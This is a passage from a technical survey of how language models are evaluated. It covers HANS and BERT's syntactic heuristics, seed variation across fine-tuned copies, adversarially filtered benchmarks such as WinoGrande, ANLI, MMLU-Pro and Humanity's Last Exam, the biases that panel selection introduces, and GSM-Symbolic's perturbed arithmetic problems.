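| Clause after a verb ("said that ..." or "remembered that ...") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Objects joined by "and" | 39% → 8% | 77% → 100% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by ...") | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

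The first two rows show real transfer. None of the added pairs contained "probably" or "certainly", yet BERT learned to treat the two words differently. Its accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped also rose from 0% to 100%.

Most of the improvement in the next two rows is over-correction. BERT learned to reject clauses after "unless", but it also rejected them after "because", so it no longer accepted that "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" implies that the banker ran. Before retraining, it could tell the two cases apart half of the time.

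BERT failed on the passives for a different reason. When the researchers withheld the passive pairs in which the hypothesis follows, they kept those in which it does not. BERT plausibly replaced its broad shortcut with a narrower one that fitted the new data, treating every passive premise as "does not follow", and so got every withheld pair wrong. The reverse happened when they withheld the other half.

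When a sentence type was left out of the added data, BERT's accuracy on that type after retraining averaged 56% across the fifteen conflict types, up from 12% before. Across the fifteen control types, however, the average fell from 98% to 73%. Overall accuracy on the omitted types therefore rose only from 55% to 64%.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a dataset that Dasgupta and colleagues built in 2018 from comparisons. For example, the model must decide whether "the dog is not more nasty than the cat" follows from "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", though most items have more adjectives. The sentences differ from those in HANS in both vocabulary and grammar. On short conflict items, BERT's score rose from 28% to 73% after retraining with all thirty HANS types. On long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. BERT still got all the control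 items right, so it had not over-corrected.

### A hundred copies of the same model

All of these BERT scores depend partly on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that picks the label.

The copies behaved very similarly on ordinary MNLI items. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on the label for 93% of the items on average. Two-thirds of the items were labelled correctly by all 100 copies.

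On HANS, the copies' scores on the conflict items for lexical overlap ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. The table compares the copies with the single BERT model in the original HANS paper.

| Conflict items | Original model | Lowest copy | Average copy | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase after a noun | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
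| Relative clause ("who the tourists saw") | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Objects joined by "and" | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Clause after "unless" | 50% | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Main clause next to an "unless" clause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

None of the copies could handle passives or the main clause next to an "unless" clause. But the finding that BERT gets every swapped sentence wrong came from one copy, and a researcher who had trained the best one would have reported 66% accuracy. This is an unusually clear example of the problem D'Amour and colleagues described, in which an ordinary test cannot distinguish models that have learned different rules.

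McCoy, Min and Linzen think that many solutions fit the MNLI training data about equally well, so small accidents determine which one a copy ends up with. Later work on the copies' weights supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that do well on lexical overlap and those that do badly fall into two separate basins of the loss. The loss stays low along a gradual path between the weights of two copies in the same basin but rises along a path between the basins, so the two groups have settled on different solutions.

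The copies also help with the worry that HANS items might trigger a "follows" answer for some reason other than overlap. There were 526 MNLI items that every copy got wrong, and in some of them the hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise but means something different. In one, a character leaves behind a horse called Whitebelly and borrows another called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two names. These sentences are natural and don't read as if they were made from a template.

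### Was it the data or the architecture?

McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models failed largely because training on MNLI did too little to favour a better rule, and not mainly because of how the networks were built. The best evidence is the retraining experiment, in which ESIM's conflict scores rose from 1% or 2% to 100% with no change to its design.

They also cited earlier research which found that BERT is good at making verbs agree with their subjects, a task that requires telling a subject from an object. BERT got 0% on sentences that swapped the two, so they argued that it seemed to have this knowledge without having learned that it mattered for inference. The 100 copies weaken this argument a little. On average they got 19% of the swapped sentences right, so some of them learned from MNLI alone to apply the knowledge.

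Retraining shows that better data can fix the problem, but a different architecture might have fixed it too. A learner with stronger built-in preferences about grammar might have needed only the 128 difficult exceptions. McCoy, Min and Linzen similarly note that children learn much the same grammar even though they hear very different sentences, and suggest building stronger grammatical preferences into models or training on sets that cover more constructions.

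SPINN's scores are the main evidence in the HANS results that architecture mattered. SPINN was trained on the same data as DA and ESIM and did better than both on the subsequence and constituent conflict items. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that MNLI contains some useful signal for a model with access to grammatical structure. But SPINN also did worse on the controls. On the constituent items, it predicted "does not follow" 11% of the time when that was correct and 7% of the time when it was wrong, a selectivity of only 4 points, so most of its advantage came from predicting "does not follow" more often. Its ten-point lead over ESIM could also be due to chance, since each model has only one reported score and the 100 copies of BERT scored from 3% to 24% on the same items.

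Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, give stronger evidence that MNLI has some usable signal. They fine-tuned BERT with the usual three passes through the data, but note that more than ten passes give significantly better HANS scores. The data and architecture are the same in both cases, so normal training stops before the model has made much use of the signal.

Other researchers have improved BERT's scores without training it on the HANS templates. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) added training examples with altered sentence structure, which raised overall accuracy on HANS from 57% to 65% and left the MNLI score at 84%. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts in the training data and reduces how much the model can gain from them. The method raised BERT's average on the conflict items for lexical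 overlap from 9.5% to 54% and lowered its MNLI score by about one point, but results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

On balance, the evidence supports McCoy and colleagues for any model that can represent word order. Changing the training data shifted ESIM's score by almost 100 points, while the four architectures trained on the same data scored within 15 points of each other on every group of conflict items. Even BERT's lead may come from its pretraining text, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. DA's architecture clearly limited it, because it cannot represent word order.

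### Newer models

Chatbots can do the task without training on MNLI. Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o, released in 2024, whether each hypothesis follows from its premise, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) tested several models on samples of HANS, with eight solved examples from another NLI dataset in the prompt.

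| Model | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% |
| Phi-4 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% |

The better models score between the Mechanical Turk participants and the linguists. All of them score far above BERT, which averaged 52% in ten new runs by Min and colleagues. Honda and Oka also showed the models examples of writing a reason for each possible label before choosing one, then had them do the same. This made little difference to GPT-4o's score but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 73% to 85%.

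Neither study splits these scores into conflict and control items, and overall accuracy on HANS can be misleading. Min and colleagues gave one set of BERT models an extra description of each sentence in AMR, a notation that sets out who does what to whom. The ordinary BERT models answered "follows" to 95% of HANS items, while those with AMR answered "does not follow" to 87%. Yet overall accuracy differed little, at 52% without AMR and 47% with it. The two sets of models are close to the follower and the rejecter described in the first section.

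With GPT-4o, AMR raised the HANS score from 82% to 87% but lowered the MNLI score from 91% to 75%. AMR made the model answer "does not follow" more often on both. Most of the extra rejections were wrong on MNLI but correct on HANS, which means that many of GPT-4o's original HANS mistakes were the ones the heuristics predict. Min and colleagues concluded that the notation exaggerates small differences in wording and doesn't help the model reason about meaning.

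Newer models fine-tuned on MNLI still do much worse on the HANS conflict items than on the controls. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored at least 92% on ordinary MNLI items and at least 99% on the HANS controls, but only 39% and 45% on the conflict items. Those conflict scores are much better than BERT's, but the gaps of 61 and 54 points between control and conflict items suggest that the heuristics still determined more than half of the answers. Gao and colleagues did not report scores from before the fine-tuning, so the models may already have relied on the heuristics.

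They then added two written descriptions to the training, one of the right approach and one of the misleading shortcut. They rewarded the model for reaching the correct label after reading the first description and penalised it for doing so after reading the second. The conflict scores rose to 47% and 50%, and the control scores fell by about a point at most.

All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, for which no HANS scores seem to be available. A high score from one of the newer models would be hard to interpret, because the test items and the code that generates them have been public since 2019.

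## Test sets made of questions that chosen models fail

McCoy and colleagues chose three heuristics before writing the HANS sentences. Researchers can also build a hard test without naming a heuristic, by giving a model many questions and keeping the ones it gets wrong. This model is called the *adversary model*.

Selecting questions that models fail can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. But a failed question isn't necessarily a conflict item, because the model may have lacked a fact, made a mistake in a long calculation, or given the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key. These tests also have no lure chosen in advance and usually no control items, so an examiner can't work out how often a heuristic determined the answer.

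### Filtering out the easy items

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 problems about ambiguous pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. By 2019 models were scoring about 90% on a version of the challenge. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that accidental patterns in the wording were helping the models.

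They paid people on Mechanical Turk to write 77,000 new problems in pairs like the trophy sentences. Other workers checked these, and about 53,000 passed. The researchers then applied a filter called AFLite:

1. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 6,000 of the problems and discarded those 6,000.
2. They used RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 problems into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
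3. They trained 64 simple classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding, each on a different random sample of 10,000 problems. Each classifier then predicted the answers to the problems outside its sample.
4. For each problem, they calculated the share of these predictions that were right. They removed the 500 problems with the highest shares, or fewer if fewer than 500 had a share of at least 75%.
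5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 on the remaining problems until a round removed fewer than 500.

AFLite's filtering left 12,282 problems. One pair it removed says that a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A solver can get both versions right by matching the pleasant word to the toy the monkey liked. That shortcut doesn't help with a pair that survived, which says that Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had "less" or "more" time to get ready for school.

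People got 94.0% of the final test problems right. RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 problems, most of which AFLite had filtered out. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training problems, it did no better than guessing, but when it trained on about 10,000 problems from the unfiltered collection, it got 74.7%. Problems that taught only misleading patterns would not have helped so much on the problems that were left, so AFLite seems to remove many straightforward examples along with the flawed ones.

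AFLite also splits up pairs. A rule that ignores the word that differs between two paired sentences gives the same answer to both, so it gets one right (the control item) and one wrong (the conflict item). AFLite may delete the control item and keep the conflict item. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the problems left after filtering have lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half.

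Models soon scored well on WinoGrande. By 2022 a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* did not consider this much progress in common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

### Writing questions against a live model

AFLite can only select from existing questions. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write new sentence-inference items while a model tried to answer them.

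Each writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model immediately gave its probability for each label. If the model's prediction was wrong, the writer explained why it might have failed. Otherwise the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Two other people then labelled each hypothesis the model had mislabelled, and a third broke ties. The researchers kept an item only if these people supported the writer's label or agreed on another.

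One passage explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The writer's hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model wrongly answered that this follows from the passage. A word-overlap rule would give the same wrong answer, although nobody had designed the procedure to target that rule.

The test sets contain only confirmed failures. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and used it as the adversary in the next round. The first adversary was a large version of BERT. In the second and third rounds, it was a group of RoBERTa models, with one picked at random to answer each turn so that writers could not rely on the quirks of a single model. Confirmed failures made up 18% of the hypotheses in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

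### Letting a panel vote

Test makers can also use a panel of models to choose which questions to keep. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did this to make a harder version of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Most leading models were scoring 86% or 87% on MMLU.

Eight small open models answered the questions. Four were versions of Llama 2, two were versions of Yi, and the others were Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Wang and colleagues removed every question that more than four of them got right, 5,886 in total. They then added questions from other sources and had GPT-4-Turbo write more wrong options, so that most questions had ten choices instead of four. Finally, experts checked the questions and found, among other faults, 350 from MMLU that had a wrong answer marked as correct.

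Builders of programming benchmarks use similar votes. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, each with tests that the code must pass. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes a hard subset of 148 tasks. According to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026), one condition for inclusion in this subset is that fewer than half of a panel of models solved the task.

### Why equally good models get unequal scores

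Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right and their mistakes are independent. A researcher keeps only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong. On these questions, the first model's original answers score 0%, while the second model's score 90%, the same as on the whole set. A weaker model with 70% accuracy and independent mistakes would score 70%, also far above the first model.

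Real models' mistakes overlap. If the second model shared 50 of the first model's 100 mistakes, it would score 50%. A closely related model, such as a version of the first with some extra training, might share 80 and score 20%. The test therefore partly measures how much a model's mistakes differ from the first model's.

Retesting the first model can raise its score, because language models don't always repeat their answers. It would get about 90 of the 100 right the second time if its mistakes were purely random, but still none if they came from a stable weakness.

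Adversarial NLI shows how large the effect can be. The first two models in the table below had the same training data, MNLI and a similar set called SNLI. Guessing gives about 33% on the adversarial rounds.

| Model | Extra training data | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 adversary) | None | 86.7% | 0% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | None | 90.8% | 47.6% | 22.1% |
| BERT | Rounds 1 and 2 | 86.3% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
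| RoBERTa (type used as round 3 adversary) | Rounds 1 and 2, and FEVER | 91.0% | 71.2% | 20.4% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by about 4 points on MNLI but by almost 48 on round 1. On round 3, where RoBERTa was the adversary, BERT is 13 points ahead in the last two rows, even though RoBERTa had more training data.

BERT had to score 0% on round 1 because the researchers had left out everything it got right. Its 0% on the HANS sentences that swapped subject and object was a discovery, since McCoy and colleagues wrote those sentences without looking at BERT's answers.

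### Eighteen adversary models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the choice of adversary much more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite with each of 18 adversary models in turn to filter four existing test sets, two of sentence inference and two of common-sense questions. They then compared fully trained versions of all 18 models on the filtered sets.

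Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

However, the ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. Phang and colleagues point out that some change is to be expected when nearly all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, because a few lucky answers can move a model several places. The changes were smaller on the common-sense questions, where the scores stayed well above chance and the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

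Luck is a less convincing explanation for the results when the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained base. All but the weakest models dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose. The weakest had little or no room to fall. The researchers had trained the adversary and the tested model separately from that base, so the two shared weaknesses from pretraining but not the exact answers that decided the filtering.

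The five people who originally labelled each MNLI or SNLI item also agreed less often on the items that survived filtering, and agreement fell further as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Keeping only the questions a model fails raises the proportion with wrong labels, even if such questions are rare to begin with. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled and a model gets 90% of the other 980 right. It fails 98 of those, and it is also marked wrong on nearly all of the mislabelled ones because its correct answers don't match the key. Mislabelled questions make up 2% of the original set but about 17% of the failures. For a model that gets 98% of the correctly labelled questions right, they make up about half of the failures.

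Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing tasks an audit had flagged as faulty raised average model scores on all five benchmarks checked, by as much as 13 percentage points on one. Some of the models' failures on those benchmarks were therefore due to faulty tasks.

### What a panel member loses by voting

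Selecting questions with a panel of models reduces each model's influence, but Li proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the questions kept, compared with its score if an outside model replaced it on the panel. The proof applies when the model is scored on the same answers that determined its vote.

The MMLU-Pro rule keeps a question if at most four of eight models answer it correctly. One model's answer affects the decision only when exactly four of the other seven are right. In that case, a wrong answer keeps the question in the test set, and a right answer removes it by raising the total to five.

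For example, suppose the panel keeps 500 questions and one member got 200 of them right, a score of 40%. Suppose an outside model then replaces that member. The new panel drops 30 questions that the member failed and the outside model solved, and adds 20 that the member solved and the outside model failed. The member now has 220 right out of 490, or 44.9%, so its own vote had lowered its score by 4.9 points. Whatever the numbers, such a swap can only remove questions that the member failed and add questions that it solved.

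Li measured this penalty with stored results from real models, using random panels and the published voting rules. To allow for the general effect of changing the panel, Li compared the effect of replacing the member with the outsider to the effect of replacing another member with the same outsider. On BigCodeBench, the penalty averaged 4.07 points on panels of 8 and 0.39 points on panels of 96, and was roughly inversely proportional to panel size. On MMLU, it shrank more slowly, from 6.48 points on panels of 8 to 1.03 on panels of 64.

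Panel members are also penalised on answers that were not used as votes. BigCodeBench presents each task in two versions, a detailed code description and a shorter instruction. When panels used their answers to the detailed version as votes, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the shorter version. Nearly a third of the penalty therefore remained when members were scored on a different set of answers.

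Models can score lower on a test set when related models helped choose its questions, even if they had no part in the choice themselves. Li compared panels of eight models that included four from one line, such as Qwen, with panels that included only one. Other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower on the questions that the panels with four kept, after adjusting for changes in similar models from other lines. The effect appeared in six of the seven lines tested, though it was always below one point.

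These differences are big enough to matter in a close contest, but the evidence that panel votes change rankings is limited. Li looked at the original MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, using 75 models, including five of the eight panel members. Between the full set and the kept questions, 261 of the 2,775 pairs of models changed order, compared with only 16 to 39 pairs for random subsets of the same size.

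Most of the 261 changes in order involved models that scored close to chance on the surviving questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets. After Li corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 261 changes was statistically significant.

The clearest changes appeared after Li added 79 models descended from the panel members. Thirty-six pairs of models then switched order by a margin that chance could not easily explain. In all 36, the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2, the line that had held half of the panel's votes.

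This is consistent with the panel putting models related to its members at a disadvantage, but doesn't prove it. The original votes are not available, and the released data don't show which questions the panel removed and which the experts removed later. Li also compared the surviving questions with random subsets of similar difficulty. The surviving questions still produced more order changes, but the matched subsets were still slightly easier. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the number of order changes was within the range for random subsets of the same size.

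### Why Humanity's Last Exam started with such low scores

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very difficult questions written by nearly 1,000 subject experts. Before anyone could submit a question, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had to try it. If it had no images, o1-mini and o1-preview had to try it too. All of the models had to get a question wrong if it required a written answer, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

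The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went to human review. A test made from all the attempted questions would have been much easier for these models. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores at launch were "partially by design".

| Model | Helped screen the questions | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
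| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text questions only) |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% (text questions only) |

o1's 8.0% was the best score on the full set. It had failed nearly all of these questions during screening, so most of its correct answers came from answering differently the second time. For this reason, the organisers warn against reading small differences near zero as progress.

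Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also scored below 7%, although neither was used to screen the questions. Screening therefore does not fully explain the low scores, and the questions were hard for the models of the time.

Phan and colleagues expected scores to rise quickly and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. A rise from 8% to 50% would be a large gain in ability, because most of the questions are ones that every screening model failed. But it would make the earlier models look worse at expert questions in general than they were, because the screening had pushed their scores towards zero.

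Some failures may also come from faulty questions. In an audit before release, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Reviewers had not been expected to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Because the screening kept questions on which models disagreed with the answer key, errors in the key were especially likely to get through.

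### The case for the method, and some repairs

The main argument for using adversary models is that ordinary tests stop being useful once most models do well on them. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Neither model was on the panel used to select the questions, so the selection penalty for panel members did not directly affect this comparison. But the new questions and extra options may account for much of the wider gap.

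AFLite can also find patterns that simpler checks miss. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of WinoGrande problems where the first option was correct and those where the second was. The distance was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after a filter based on individual words, and 0.12 after AFLite. The pattern in the monkey sentences depends on how the whole sentence fits together, so counting words doesn't reveal it.

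There is also good evidence that people who write questions to fool a model find real weaknesses. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without the adversarial items and compared the two versions on separate tests. The extra data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62% to 81% and also improved its score on antonyms. Its score on a word-overlap test stayed at about 67%, so the benefit did not extend to every shortcut. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did unusually badly on the rounds written against it, but those rounds were hard for almost every model they tried.

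These findings support using such tests to find weaknesses and provide training data, but give less support for using them to compare a model with its own adversary. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's score. Li suggests that test builders name the panel members and their model lines, publish the voting rule and each member's answers, and report the scores of voting models and related models separately.

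A larger or more varied panel would reduce the penalty for each member, but it would not solve the problem of disputed answers, because every adversary that Phang and colleagues tried tended to select items with low agreement among annotators. They suggest collecting more human labels for such items and asking models to predict the distribution of people's answers instead of a single correct one. For questions with a definite answer, people need to check the answer key after filtering, as the MMLU-Pro team did. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* recommends publishing scores that account for flagged tasks alongside the raw scores.

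Another option is to split the models into two groups, use one to choose the questions, and score only the other. Li notes that this stops a model from being penalised by questions chosen because it failed them, but may not protect a model closely related to those in the first group.

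## Arithmetic problems with changed numbers and irrelevant facts

Most word problems in school textbooks give exactly the numbers needed to solve them, so a pupil can do well by using every number and picking whichever operation gives a plausible result.

In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), a team of mathematics educators in Grenoble reported giving 97 pupils aged about seven to nine a question that has no answer. They told the pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the pupils worked out an age from the two numbers.

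The team then gave similar problems to 13 classes. About three-quarters of the younger pupils gave an age, compared with about a third of those aged roughly nine to eleven. One older pupil had to find the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. The pupil added to get 130 and subtracted to get 120, thought both were too big, then divided to get 25, which seemed all right.

Another child worked out their own age from a sentence about pencils and got 20. When an adult objected that the child knew this was wrong, the child blamed the adult for not giving the right numbers.

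### Turning one problem into fifty

Many developers test language models on GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems with worked answers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that contamination had inflated the scores, so in *GSM-Symbolic* they turned 100 of the test questions into templates.

One of these questions describes a collection of 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The number of bouncy balls is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The question's template keeps the story and the formula but leaves gaps for the names and numbers. It also sets a range for each number and any conditions, such as a whole-number answer. A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions each.

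Changing the numbers in a problem can catch a model that has memorised the original answer, but not one that uses every number it is given, because the changed problem still needs all its numbers. To catch that heuristic, Mirzadeh and colleagues made a second set, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause that sounds relevant but requires no operation. The clause leaves the correct answer unchanged, unlike an edit that reverses the answer to a well-known riddle.

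In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than usual. How many does he have in total? Small kiwis still count, so the answer is

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and gave the lure answer, 185. If the clause had said that Oliver threw away five kiwis, 185 would have been correct, and the two versions would have formed a matched pair.

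Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in each prompt. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
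| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Changing the names and numbers lowered these models' scores by at most 8 points, and o1-mini's score rose slightly. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered scores by a further 15 to 63 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted both drops, and the variation between the 50 tests, as signs that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

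### How much variation to expect from chance

A model's score on 100 questions would vary even if its ability stayed the same. If it has a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, the standard error of its score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. About 95% of its scores would fall between 84% and 96%. Across 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 4.5 standard errors apart, or 13 to 14 points.

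The same calculation predicts a gap of roughly 18 points between the best and worst scores of Gemma2-9B, which averaged about 79%, and roughly 17 points for Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged about 82%. The actual gaps, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found notable, were smaller, at more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* and concluded that the variation was unsurprising.

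The real scores probably varied less than predicted because each test uses the same 100 templates. Suppose a model always solves 80 of them and solves each of the other 20 60% of the time. It averages 92%, but only those 20 add variation, so the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 2.7.

Chance also affects the comparison with the original questions, since each model's original score comes from a single test of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's fall from 88.0% to 82.1% is less than two standard errors. Ivanova and colleagues analysed the 25 models separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new versions, while one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better.

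Even some of those four results are doubtful. The published table gives Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the new questions, 74.6%, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse, also has the same score on the new questions as its instruction-tuned version. A copying error could explain both matches.

There is still some evidence of a general fall. Ivanova and colleagues picked seven models from different families or developers, to make the results closer to independent, and found a fall that was just significant at the 5% level. A second choice of seven gave slightly weaker evidence.

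In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the falls are not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a school problem will solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so answers shouldn't be modelled as weighted coin tosses. They also showed that Gemma2-9b sometimes failed questions it had previously solved when only the names had changed, so new arithmetic can't explain those failures. This is good evidence that the model was inconsistent, but it doesn't show that its average ability was lower on the new questions, which the contamination argument depends on.

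### Harder sums

The new numbers also made some of the sums harder. In the toy template, the number of bouncy balls ranges from 85 to 200 and the total from 100 to 500, so the program could never produce the original question, which had 14 balls and 62 toys.

Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, then used those error rates to estimate the chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimates come from one template, which may not be typical.

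Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of getting them all right by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8. Arithmetic errors therefore probably explain part of the model's fall, but not most of it.

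Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Their analysis accounted for some templates being harder than others, so it suits the question better than comparing two overall scores. Eight models did significantly worse on the new versions. The new questions had larger numbers on average, and accounting for this removed the significant difference in four of the eight. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

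Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions of the problems with one or two extra steps. Scores fell and varied more, and the researchers took this as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder. But extra steps also create more chances for arithmetic mistakes, and scores vary more as they approach 50%. The fall on GSM-NoOp is the best supported of the original findings. Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for all 25 models.

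### Is it the number or the clause?

Adding a clause makes a problem longer and usually adds another number, and either change could confuse a model. Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these effects in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Apple has not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Qu and Gomes wrote their own with help from Claude Opus 4.7. They also wrote harmless clauses, some of which mentioned the same number only as description.

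| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Harmless, without a number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Harmless, with a number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant but suggests an operation | 78.0% | 55.6% |
| Relevant, adds a step | 91.2% | 76.1% |

Extra length made almost no difference. An unused number lowered scores by 4 to 7 points, and wording that suggested an operation lowered them by another 12 to 23. The models were much more likely to go wrong when the clause resembled a step in a calculation, so they weren't simply using every number.

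The last row works as a rough control, because a model that ignored every added clause would fail those questions. Both models did better when they had to use the clause than when they had to ignore it, even though using it took an extra step.

Qu and Gomes also looked for where in Llama-3.3-70B the mistake arises. For questions the model got wrong, they replaced its internal representation of the text with the one from the harmless version. In the first 22 of its 80 layers, this fully restored the model's support for the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments suggested that the model selects its operations between these layers. The misleading clause therefore seems to cause a wrong plan rather than errors in arithmetic. However, a reasonable misreading of the question would also produce a wrong plan.

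### An irrelevant fact or a hint?

People usually mention things for a reason. If someone says five kiwis were small and then asks for a total, a listener may suspect the small ones aren't supposed to count. On this view, 185 is a sensible guess about what the asker meant.

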